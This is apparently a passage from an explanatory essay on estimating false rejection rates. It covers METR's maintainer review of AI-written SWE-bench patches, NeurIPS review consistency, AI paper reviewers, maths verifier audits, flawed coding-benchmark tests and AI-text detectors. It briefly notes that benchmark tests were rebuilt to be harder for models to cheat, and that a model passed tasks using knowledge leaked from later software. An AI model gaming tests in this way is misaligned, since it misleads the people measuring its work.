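In March 2026, METR published a similar test with software. It mainly aimed to find out whether AI-written code that passes the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified is good enough for real projects. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. Together these projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

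The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes, a random half of the benchmark's reference solutions for the three projects. The projects had already merged all 47 into their software. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes, but METR didn't tell them which, or that those changes had been merged.

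METR tried to keep the reviewing realistic. The maintainers worked on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of each problem, and either accepted a change or requested further work. They reviewed different changes for the same problem in separate rounds, and didn't become noticeably stricter or more lenient in later rounds. However, they didn't have the automatic checks that projects normally run, so METR told them the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because the models hadn't been told to write proper ones.

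The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes (32 of 47), a figure METR calls the golden baseline, and rejected 15 that the projects had merged. If all 47 were good, the maintainers' false rejection rate was 32%. That rate doesn't measure any AI judge, but it gives a human level for comparison. An AI reviewer that rejected a quarter of the same changes would be doing better than the maintainers, provided that it accepted no more bad code than they did.

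### Dividing by the baseline

METR reasoned that if a model's changes were all as good as the merged human ones, these reviewers would accept about 68% of them, so it divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% has an adjusted rate of 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

If the maintainers never accept a bad change, this 50% is the share of the model's changes that are good. Otherwise it is only the upper bound p ÷ q1 described earlier. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, the Rogan–Gladen correction would put the true share at 41%.

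The division also assumes that the maintainers reject good AI changes at the same rate as good human ones. If they accepted only half of the good AI changes, the true share would be 34 ÷ 50, or 68%. The assumption may not hold, because a maintainer might recognise an old merged change and approve it with little scrutiny, or recognise the style of AI-written code and examine it more closely. Human contributors also usually revise their work after feedback before a project merges it, whereas each model had a single attempt.

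A safer reading of the 50%, requiring neither assumption, is that the maintainers accepted the model's changes half as often as they accepted human changes that the projects had previously merged.

The baseline is imprecise. For 32 acceptances out of 47, the Wilson interval runs from about 54% to 80%. Dividing the model's 34% by those values instead of by 68% gives a range of 43% to 63% around its adjusted score of 50%, even if the 34% is exact. METR acknowledges that its error bars leave out this uncertainty. The interval also treats the 47 verdicts as independent, although they came from only four people, one of whom may have been unusually strict.

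The uncertainty in the baseline affects the study's main finding. On average, the models' scores on the automatic tests were 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates with the maintainers, and 24.2 points higher after dividing the acceptance rates by the baseline. These gaps imply average scores of about 58% from the tests and 23% from the maintainers. (METR assumed the maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, and checked this on a small sample; see *Audits that start from the rejected cases*.) A baseline of 54% would shrink the adjusted gap to about 15 points, and one of 80% would widen it to about 29. Including the baseline's uncertainty would raise the gap's standard error from the published 2.7 points to roughly 4.3. But the baseline would have to be as low as 40% for the gap to disappear, so METR's conclusion that the tests overstated how much of the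 code was ready to merge seems to hold for these models.

### Why reviewers reject work that passed before

Some of the 15 rejections were probably close calls. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being fit to merge, and about 85% of the human changes scored at least 80%. Only about seven scored lower, so at least half of the 15 rejected changes must have scored 80% or more. Many of these might have passed on another day or with another maintainer.

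Standards may also have changed, so a maintainer might reject old code for not following a style that the project didn't require at the time. A reviewer who doesn't know why the contributor chose an odd-looking design may reject the code and ask for a more conventional one. The missing automatic checks may also have made some maintainers more cautious.

Finally, the original merge may have been a mistake that the second reviewer caught. If this explains five of the 15 rejections, the false rejection rate is 10 ÷ 42, or 24%, and the baseline rises to 76%. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% would then reach 45% of the baseline instead of 50%.

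A count of rejections can't distinguish between these causes. A team could learn more by sending a random sample of the changes, both accepted and rejected, to several other reviewers along with the original discussion. If the reviewers disagree about a change, it was probably borderline. If they all reject it for the same bug, merging it was probably a mistake.

### How often human committees disagree about accepted papers

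The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested its own reviewers this way. In 2014 the organisers sent the same 166 submissions to two committees. Neither committee knew which papers the other was also judging, and they disagreed on 43.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), who organised the second experiment, report in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* that each 2014 committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the other accepted. The often-quoted figure of about 57% is too high. It comes from Price (2014), in *The NIPS Experiment*, who calculated it soon after the conference, assuming that each committee had accepted 22.5% of the papers, when they had accepted about 25%.

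The second experiment covered 882 papers. The published totals imply these results:

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 580 |

The two committees made 401 acceptances in total, and the other committee rejected the paper in 203 of those cases (50.6%). Committees that accepted the same number of papers at random would have rejected about 77% of each other's choices. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees for ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Its simulation for 2021, with three reviewers on each committee, produced about as much disagreement as NeurIPS found that year.

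A conference has limited places and must turn away some papers that are good enough, so the committees did not necessarily misjudge half of the good papers. In one of Price's models, half of the submissions are poor and every committee rejects them, while a coin toss decides the rest. Each committee then accepts 25% of the papers and rejects half of the other's choices. This is very close to what happened in 2014, even though no committee in the model misreads a paper.

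Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the area chairs, who oversee the reviews and recommend a decision, about the papers on which the committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the area chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee had been right. At least one area chair responded for 99 of the 203 papers, so the survey may over-represent the more diligent area chairs.

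A rejection rate like this depends on how selective the judge is. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers its two committees picked for talks (orals and spotlights), the committees would have chosen 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three. Each would have rejected nearly 90% of the other's choices.

The committees differed in their reasons as well as their verdicts. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared the reviews of accepted papers from the 2021 experiment. Only about one criticism in eight had an exact match in the other committee's reviews, and about one in three had a loose match. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), an analysis of the 2014 experiment, found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers.

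Acceptance by one committee is therefore weak evidence that a paper belongs in a known-good set. The 99 papers that both committees accepted would make a more reliable set, though probably an unusually easy one.

### AI reviewers on accepted papers

An AI reviewer usually produces a list of criticisms and only sometimes a verdict, so some researchers report errors per paper and others report errors per criticism. The two rates can be very different.

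In *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, Jin (2026) measured both by running four public review systems on 24 accepted and 24 rejected AI safety papers from three machine-learning conferences. One system used a single prompt. The others were the reviewer from the AI Scientist project; OpenAIReview, a tool from a Chicago laboratory; and MARG, in which several AI agents discuss the paper. Two of the systems ran on both Claude Opus and GPT-4o, making six combinations of system and model.

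Jin's "false decisive rate" is the share of a system's criticisms of accepted papers that the system treated as decisive, meaning serious enough to block acceptance. Jin assumes that an accepted paper has no decisive flaw, because the area chair didn't treat any criticism of it as a reason to reject. Jin doesn't count a decisive criticism as false if the human reviewers had raised the same problem and considered it resolved, but the fix was missing from the version the system read.

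| System | Model | Criticisms per paper | False decisive rate (per criticism) | Accepted papers rejected (per paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Claude Opus | 10.6 | 49% | 97% |
| AI Scientist | Claude Opus | 11.5 | 36% | 92% |
| OpenAIReview | Claude Opus | 8.3 | 37% | 65% |
| Single prompt | GPT-4o | 5.2 | 25% | 36% |
| AI Scientist | GPT-4o | 4.8 | 55% | 96% |
| MARG | GPT-4o | 10.1 | 10% | 21% |

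Only the last column gives a false rejection rate for papers. When both used Claude Opus, the AI Scientist reviewer and OpenAIReview treated almost the same share of criticisms as decisive, but one rejected 92% of the accepted papers and the other 65%. A system can also lower its share of decisive criticisms by adding trivial ones. When Jin counted only the three most severe criticisms of each paper, MARG's share rose from 10% to 28%.

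The last column also needs caution, because only the AI Scientist reviewer gives explicit decisions. Jin inferred the others from the text of the reviews and counted ambiguous ones as rejections. By that method, 3% of the accepted papers passed under the single prompt with Claude Opus. When one person judged the same reviews by their tone, 42% would have passed.

Even so, the AI Scientist reviewer's 92% and 96% are far above the 50% for human committees at NeurIPS, and two features of the test should have lowered them. Jin chose papers with clear area chair decisions, which a second human committee would probably have agreed on more often than usual. The systems also read the final versions of the accepted papers, which the authors could improve after review. On the other hand, Jin switched off the AI Scientist reviewer's usual worked examples, and GPT-4o is an old model.

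Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) report only a rate per criticism in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They tested 12 review systems on 15 recent preprints in astrophysics, and 11 of the systems on 15 in machine learning. They inserted errors into some copies and left others clean, though the preprints could contain mistakes of their own and hadn't necessarily passed peer review. Language models and automatic calculations then checked each problem the systems reported in the clean copies.

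Apart from two small open-weight systems, every system was clearly wrong in less than 9% of its reports on astrophysics, and most were below 10% on machine learning. But when the stronger systems reported mathematical errors, 30% of those reports were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of reports about general issues.

These percentages are fractions of the problems reported, so they resemble the share of rejects that were acceptable, not the false rejection rate. They can rise even when the number of false reports falls. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 12 false reports out of 131 (9%) with a one-sentence prompt and nine out of 69 (13%) with detailed instructions. The percentages also can't be converted into a rate per paper without knowing how the false reports were spread across the papers. If a journal rejected every paper with at least one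 false report, those nine could lead it to reject between one and nine of the 15 papers, or 7% to 60%.

### Scores and systematic errors

A system that scores whole papers gives a false-rejection rate per paper once somebody sets a cutoff. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) tested AIPR, a commercial system that Georgantas founded and operates, on 300 ICLR submissions. The conference had rejected 150 of them and accepted 100 as posters and 50 as orals. Georgantas fixed the analysis plan before comparing any scores with the decisions, and AIPR scored the versions first submitted to the conference.

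When GPT-5.4-mini, a cheaper model, scored the papers, the lowest-scoring fifth included six of the 150 that ICLR had accepted, two of them orals. A conference that rejected that fifth would have a false rejection rate of 4% (Wilson interval about 2% to 8%) and would let through 97 of the 150 papers that ICLR had rejected. Also rejecting the papers in the next-lowest score group would raise the false rejection rate to 12% and reduce the number of ICLR-rejected papers let through to 57.

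The 4% can't be compared directly with the 50% at NeurIPS because the judges weren't equally selective. A random fifth of the papers would have included about 20% of the accepted ones, whereas random committees at NeurIPS would have rejected 77%.

Georgantas also describes two orals that AIPR underrated when it ran on the stronger GPT-5.4. They scored 74 and 75, below a rejected paper that scored 77. In both cases AIPR criticised claims that went beyond the evidence. Human reviewers had made similar objections but valued the contribution more. Neither oral was a false rejection at the proposed cutoff, since the lowest fifth ended at 70, but rejecting everything below 76 would have rejected both.

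In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested AI reviewers on 50 accepted and 50 rejected ICLR papers, and the best reviewer matched 80% of the decisions. Its false rejection rate could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, depending on how many of its 20 errors were on accepted papers. The researchers also paired papers about the limitations and risks of AI models with papers about new methods that had received the same scores from human reviewers. Three language models scored the papers about limitations and risks 0.3 to 0.5 points lower on average, on a ten-point scale. Most of the human-written papers that still scored poorly after five rounds of revision were also about limitations or risks, and ICLR had accepted several of them.

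A second AI reviewer can repeat errors like these. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models can disagree much less often than the NeurIPS committees did. A second human committee may well accept a paper that the first rejected by chance, but if one language model marks a paper down because of its subject, other models may do the same. Dividing by a baseline wouldn't correct this either. If an AI reviewer accepted 80% of good papers about methods and 40% of good papers about risks, dividing both by an average of 70% would still leave the methods papers with twice the score of the risk papers.

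## Audits that start from the rejected cases

A team can also look for false rejections without collecting good cases in advance, by asking experts how many of the judge's past rejections deserved acceptance. The experts see real work, including kinds of good answers that nobody would have thought to put in a known-good set. This gives the share of rejected cases that were acceptable. To turn that into a false rejection rate, the team also needs to know how many cases the judge accepted and roughly how many of those were good.

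### Converting one rate into the other

Suppose a verifier marks 1,000 answers and rejects 300. Experts find that 38.5% of the rejected answers (about 116) were correct. Of the 700 accepted answers, 99% (693) were correct. The verifier therefore rejected about 116 of 809 correct answers, a false rejection rate of about 14%.

In general, if the judge rejects a share R of all cases, a share w of the rejects were acceptable, and a share v of the accepted cases were acceptable, then

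false rejection rate = R·w ÷ [R·w + (1 − R)·v]

The result depends heavily on R. With w fixed at 38.5% and v at 99%, the false rejection rate can be almost anything:

| Answers rejected, out of 1,000 | Correct answers rejected | Correct answers accepted | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39 | 891 | 4% |
| 300 | 116 | 693 | 14% |
| 600 | 231 | 396 | 37% |
| 900 | 347 | 99 | 78% |

The false rejection rate depends much less on v, the share of accepted answers that are correct, when the judge accepts most answers. If only 90% of the 700 accepted answers were correct, the rate would be 15.5% instead of 14.3%. Setting v to 100% gives the lowest possible rate, 14.2%, so a team that has audited only the rejected answers can still state a minimum.

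This design also uses the experts' time well, because they check only rejected answers, where all the false rejections are. If they check a random 100 of the 300 rejects and find 38 or 39 correct, the 95% interval for the false rejection rate runs from about 11% to 17%, taking the 99% as known. If the verifier instead rejected 14 of 100 known-good answers, the interval would be wider, from about 8% to 22%.

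### 226,000 rejected maths answers

Before training TinyV, Xu and colleagues carried out an audit of this kind. They had a language model answer each of over 250,000 maths problems four times, and kept the 226,000 answers that were in the required format but that the rule-based Prime Verifier had rejected. Two other language models then marked these again, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if both models accepted it. By that test, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct.

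The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 answers that both models had marked correct, and disagreed with the models about one. Few of these apparent false rejections can therefore have been justified. The researchers didn't check the other 139,000 answers, which at least one model had marked wrong. Some of those were probably correct too, so the share of rejections that were false may be higher than 38.5%.

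The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, which the rules couldn't compare. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as writing an interval where the key has an inequality.

The 38.5% is a share of the answers marked incorrect, as the paper's introduction states. The abstract instead reports false negatives in "over 38% of model-generated responses", which can't be right. The model wrote about a million answers, so 38% would be 380,000, far more than the 226,000 rejected answers in the audit. The 87,000 errors are about 9% of all the answers.

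The false rejection rate was probably a little over 10%. If Prime Verifier had accepted all the other 774,000 answers, and all of those were correct, the rate would be 87,000 ÷ (87,000 + 774,000), or 10.1%. Some of the 774,000 must have been wrong or in the wrong format, which would raise the rate somewhat.

Later papers have not always distinguished the two quantities. Gupta and Joshi correctly quote the result as a share of rejected responses. *Where the Verifier Fails* cites a false-negative rate of 38% and credits it to Cai and colleagues, but the figure appears to be this same share of rejects. The difference matters when correcting a score. If a verifier accepts 70% of a model's answers, a false rejection rate of 10% gives the upper bound of 78% calculated earlier, but 38.5% would give 0.70 ÷ 0.615, or an impossible 114%.

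Counting questions instead of answers gives yet another figure. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with Prime Verifier, by the end of training the verifier had rejected at least one correct answer to 46.7% of the questions. But the model had answered each question up to 96 times, so even a low false rejection rate per answer would have affected many questions. Audits of coding benchmarks mostly count tasks, so their figures should be read with the same care.

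### Coding tasks that a strong model kept failing

Each task in SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes, starts from a real change to an open-source project. The model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, but not the tests. To pass, its code must pass the tests that failed before the original change and passed after it, as well as tests that passed both times, which check that nothing else has broken.

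OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might fail valid solutions. One task asked for a fix to a setting that the software ignored, but its test required a warning that the description never mentioned, in the exact words the original programmers used.

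The 61.1% is probably too high. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI used the most severe rating. If each developer wrongly flagged 10% of sound tasks, and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one of the three would flag 27% of them. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, but it wanted a clean benchmark and had enough tasks to lose some good ones. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed this review.

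The audit of February 2026 returned to those 500. OpenAI ran its o3 model on every task 64 times and picked the 138 that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks:

| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details of one particular solution | 49 | 35.5% |
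| Tests too wide: they check behaviour that the description doesn't ask for | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

The `get_annotation` task from the first section is an example of a task with narrow tests. It comes from Pylint, a project that includes a tool for drawing diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that the tool ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that show what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted the diagram to show `a : String` for a variable `a` marked as text.

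The programmer who fixed this put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests begin by importing that function by name. Another programmer could solve the problem equally well by giving the function a different name or extending an existing one. Python would then fail to import `get_annotation` and stop before running any test in that file.

A task from SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, shows the other main flaw. The original change fixed three separate faults in one function, but the task describes only one of them. According to OpenAI, models often fixed the described fault and then failed the tests for the other two. These are false rejections if a solution only has to fix what the task describes, but not if it has to fix everything the original change did, since the project's maintainers would still have had two faults to fix.

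Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that an estimate for all 500 tasks would need a representative sample. But if the engineers were right about the 82 tasks, the audit does show that at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed.

The 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently are probably sounder, but its success doesn't prove that their tests are fair, because a model may have seen the original solution in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned of the parameter from a later version of the software.

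### Reference solutions that pass by design

A team that used the reference solutions as its known-good set would find none of these flaws. The programmer who wrote each solution usually wrote its tests too, and the benchmark's builders kept only tasks whose tests pass with that solution in place. METR confirms that every reference solution passes.

The engineers found 49 tasks whose tests fail many working solutions, yet none of the 500 reference solutions were rejected. The measured false rejection rate is therefore 0%, with an upper limit of 0.6% by the rule of three. The faulty tests don't affect this measurement because the set contains only one solution to each task, the one that the programmer wrote the tests around.

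Good solutions often differ from the reference. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct code changes written by repair programs, in which 45 differed in form from the developers' own and some changed a different part of the code. Suppose a quarter of all good solutions to a set of tasks differ from the reference, and the tests reject 30% of those but none of the others. The tests then falsely reject 7.5% of good solutions, and running them on more reference solutions would not reveal this.

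Running the reference solution is worthwhile because a test that rejects it is faulty or doesn't run properly. To find out whether the tests accept other correct solutions, a team needs some written by people or models that have not seen the reference.

### Why METR found so few false rejections

METR's study of code reviewers, described in the previous section, included a small audit that seems to contradict OpenAI's. To check its assumption about changes that failed the benchmark's tests, METR showed the maintainers 31 such changes, covering 27 problems. The maintainers found valid changes among them for only one of the 27 problems (3.7%).

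Chance explains part of the difference. The Wilson interval for one in 27 runs from 0.7% to 18%, so the result is compatible with a much higher rate, though not with 59.4%. METR also says it didn't choose the 31 changes at random. They came from a pilot and a later check.

The two audits also counted different things. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether the tests had rejected an acceptable one. A flawed test can still lead to a correct rejection, as when a model's change to Pylint lacks `get_annotation` and also draws the wrong diagram.

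METR's maintainers also applied a stricter standard. They judged whether a change was fit to merge, considering its style and its effects on other code, and accepted only about 40% of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. A working but untidy change that failed an unfair test would count as a false rejection by OpenAI's standard but not by METR's.

The two results can both be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 10 of the 27 problems had flawed tests, the model's code did what the description asked on half of those, and the maintainers accepted 40% of the working changes. The maintainers would then have found two problems with a wrongly rejected change, so finding only one would not be surprising.

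METR calls the 3.7% a false-negative rate, but it is a share of rejected changes and has to be converted to a share of acceptable ones. By the averages given earlier, about 58% of the models' changes passed the tests, and 23% both passed the tests and satisfied the maintainers. The tests therefore rejected 42 of every 100 changes, and 3.7% of those is about 1.6 wrongly rejected changes. That makes the false rejection rate about 1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 23), or 6%, with an interval of about 1% to 25% because the 3.7% comes from one case in 27. The estimate is rough, since METR counted problems in the audit but changes in the main study. It is the closest figure to a false rejection rate for SWE-bench Verified by a maintainer's standard, but it is too uncertain to show that the tests are fair.

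### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's later audit screened a whole benchmark instead of starting from one model's failures. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, and the best models' scores on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter first examined each task, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task by running the tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task.

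The agents and the researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the counts exclude any flaws the filter missed.

One of OpenAI's four categories of flaw, tests that check too little, causes false acceptances by letting incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the totals fall to about 25% for the engineers and 23% for the agents. The remaining flaws are overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions, all of which can make a good solution fail. The two reviews therefore gave similar counts of tasks with these flaws, and differed mainly on how many tasks are too easy to pass.

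Some of the unfair tests are very simple. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

An audit that starts from failures will seldom find lenient tests, because lenient tests produce passes. An earlier LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly drawn tasks and reports that lenient tests were the most common problem. The audit also found a test that accepts only a wrong solution. One project's operator for checking that a value is not in a list originally did the opposite. The project later fixed it, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests, so a correct operator fails them.

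*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned version of the benchmark, repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89. That is about two thirds of the tasks, far more than 30%, but many of them may have been usable, since the builders also made the tests harder to cheat. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours deciding which reported problems were real. They checked each repair by blind re-implementation, in which somebody solves the task again without seeing the reference solution. Each new solution is the kind of known-good case that the original benchmark lacked.

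### Automatically generated tests

Benchmark builders increasingly have language models write tests, often to catch wrong solutions that the original tests accept. These new tests can reject many correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of tests that a language model had written to repair weak ones. In that audit, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

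Running the reference solution can greatly reduce false rejections. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) ran model-written tests for short programs on correct solutions that had not been used to write or repair the tests. The false rejection rates ranged from 58% to 92%. Discarding every set of tests that rejected the reference solution lowered the rate to 5% or less. Many of the faulty tests expected the wrong output, so any correct program, including the reference, would expose them. Others required an error message for inputs that the task never mentioned.

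The same check helps much less when a test follows the reference too closely. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) examined 30 larger coding tasks whose model-written tests often required details of the reference solution. These tests rejected 68.0% of one AI model's correct solutions and 80.9% of another's. After the researchers' system revised the tests, the rates fell to about 34% and 49%, but false acceptances rose by 16 to 18 percentage points. The researchers chose tasks whose tests their system had flagged for revision, so the original rates are higher than they would be in a random sample. Another language model, GPT-6 Astra, judged which solutions were correct, and the analysis excluded ambiguous ones.

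Leaving out ambiguous cases can hide most of the uncertainty in an audit. Wu and colleagues discuss PatchDiff, a study that generated tests to find differences between AI-written code and the reference solution. The tests flagged 260 of 877 code changes that had already passed SWE-bench Verified. The researchers examined 77 of the flagged changes by hand and found 22 incorrect and four correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. If a benchmark rejected every flagged change, the share of rejected changes that were acceptable could be anywhere from 4 in 77 (5%) to 55 in 77 (71%). Counting only the decided cases would give a single figure of 4 in 26 (15%).

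A team can also audit the rejections within a known-good set. In another study that Wu and colleagues describe, researchers ran generated tests on 257 repairs to Java programs that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Sixteen repairs failed, an apparent false rejection rate of 6.2%. When the researchers checked those 16, they found that ten were wrong and only six had been falsely rejected. Removing the ten leaves 6 false rejections among 247 repairs, or 2.4%. As with the customer replies in the first section, rechecking only the rejected cases can only lower the rate, so the researchers would also need to recheck a sample of the 241 repairs that passed.

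## Text written before ChatGPT as a test of AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector should accept any text that a person wrote, however badly. Human authorship is hard to certify because nobody can tell for sure from the text alone who wrote it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Before then, few people had a tool that could write a passable essay, so a text with a reliable earlier date was almost certainly written by a person. A detector that flags such a text as AI-written is almost certainly wrong.

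Text written shortly before ChatGPT's release is less certain to be human-written than older text, because earlier language models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, had already produced some of the text on the web. The date also has to be trustworthy. A copy archived in 2020 is better evidence than a file that somebody could have edited since.

### The 2023 study of non-native writers

Weixin Liang and colleagues published the best-known evidence of false rejections in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89. The average was 5.1% on 88 essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Different Time, Different Language*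 (2026).

Several early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words in a text. Machine writing tends to be predictable, and so does writing by people with a limited vocabulary in their second language. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) reports that when the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average rate at which detectors flagged them as AI-written fell from 61.3% to 11.6%.

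The two groups of writers differed in age and in the essays they had to write, as well as in native language, so language may not explain the whole gap. Schnell also warns that the results don't necessarily apply to current detectors.

### Admissions essays

Newer commercial detectors make far fewer of these errors, at least on graduate admissions essays. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote at least five essays. They ran the essays through the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram and treated every flag from 2020 to 2022 as an error.

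Both detectors can label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed", and GPTZero also gives a confidence level. The error rate depends heavily on which of these verdicts count as a flag. The table gives the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay.

| What counts as a flag | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
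| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 4.0% | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 6.4% | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 6.3% | 7.2% | 11.9% |

A university would wrongly suspect about eight in every 1,000 honest applicants under the strictest GPTZero rule and about 60 under the loosest.

The rates for single essays are much lower than the rates per applicant. In 2020, the loosest GPTZero rule flagged 1.4% of essays, but each applicant had at least five essays that could be flagged. If errors on an applicant's essays were unrelated, five essays at 1.4% each would give a rate of about 6.8% per applicant, close to the 6.4% in the table. A university that investigates people needs the rate per applicant.

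The figures for 2022 are less certain than those for 2020 and 2021 because the application deadline was 1 December, the day after ChatGPT's release. Flag rates were higher than in 2021 under all six rules, and the rise from 7.2% to 11.9% under Pangram's looser rule is too large to be due to chance. Some applicants may have used earlier AI writing tools, so some of these flags may have been correct.

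Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher error rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. That is encouraging, but applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many TOEFL candidates. Running today's detectors on the original 91 essays might not settle the question either, because the essays are well known and developers may have trained on them.

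The researchers first removed headers and essay questions from the files, which changed the labels of 2.7% of all the essays, mostly from "AI" to something else. A university that doesn't remove them could therefore get a higher error rate than the one in the table.

### Academic writing by non-native speakers

Free detectors vary much more. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained 104,752 documents that non-native speakers had sent to a professional editing service between 2018 and 2022. Most were academic papers or application essays. The researchers ran 13 freely available detectors on each document, before and after a human editor had improved the English. These are the results for seven of them:

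| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LastDE+ | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

(The paper's main results give different figures for some detectors, such as 88.3% for RADAR before editing, but much the same range.)

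The same human editing made some detectors more likely to flag text as AI-written and others less likely. These detectors are therefore responding partly to style and not only to who or what wrote the text.

The highest false rejection rates are largely due to the cutoff. The researchers converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. Log-rank gave the human documents an average score of 0.98, so it flagged them all. A team could lower Log-rank's rate to 5% by using the old documents' scores to set a higher cutoff, as described earlier, but that wouldn't show whether the detector could still catch machine writing.

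The lowest rates, such as the 0.1% for Binoculars, are also hard to interpret, because the study included no AI-written texts for comparison.

### Old webpages as controls for new ones

Old text can also help researchers measure how much AI writing there is now. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used 71 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive, covering January 2019 to August 2026. The 30 snapshots from before January 2022 served as controls, a cutoff chosen because the GPT-3.5 models came into circulation that year.

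Their main detector was a free model from Pangram, with its cutoff set to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard benchmark. On the control snapshots, the same cutoff flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The benchmark therefore greatly understated the error rate on real webpages.

A difference of this size can transform an estimate of how much AI text there is. Suppose the detector flags 30% of a group of recent pages, and catches 72.5% of AI-written pages, roughly what the researchers found on benchmarks. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives these results:

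| Assumed false rejection rate | Estimated share of AI-written pages |
|---|---|
| 1% (benchmark) | 41% |
| 4.5% (old English pages) | 38% |
| 28.5% (old bilingual pages) | 3% |

The errors also clustered by website, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates rather than to the writing. The detector could therefore flag nearly every page on a few sites even though its average error rate is 4.5%.

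Some of the flagged pages might have been early machine writing. To check, Visokay and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the control pages. The free model had flagged 1,593 of these pages. Pangram 4 flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593. This suggests that nearly all of the free model's flags were errors. Pangram 4's own false rejection rate was about 0.01%, with an upper limit of about 0.04% if the pages are treated as independent.

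The second detector, a version of Binoculars, was hardly better than guessing on webpages, where its estimated Youden's J was between −0.06 and 0.04.

### A sample with no errors

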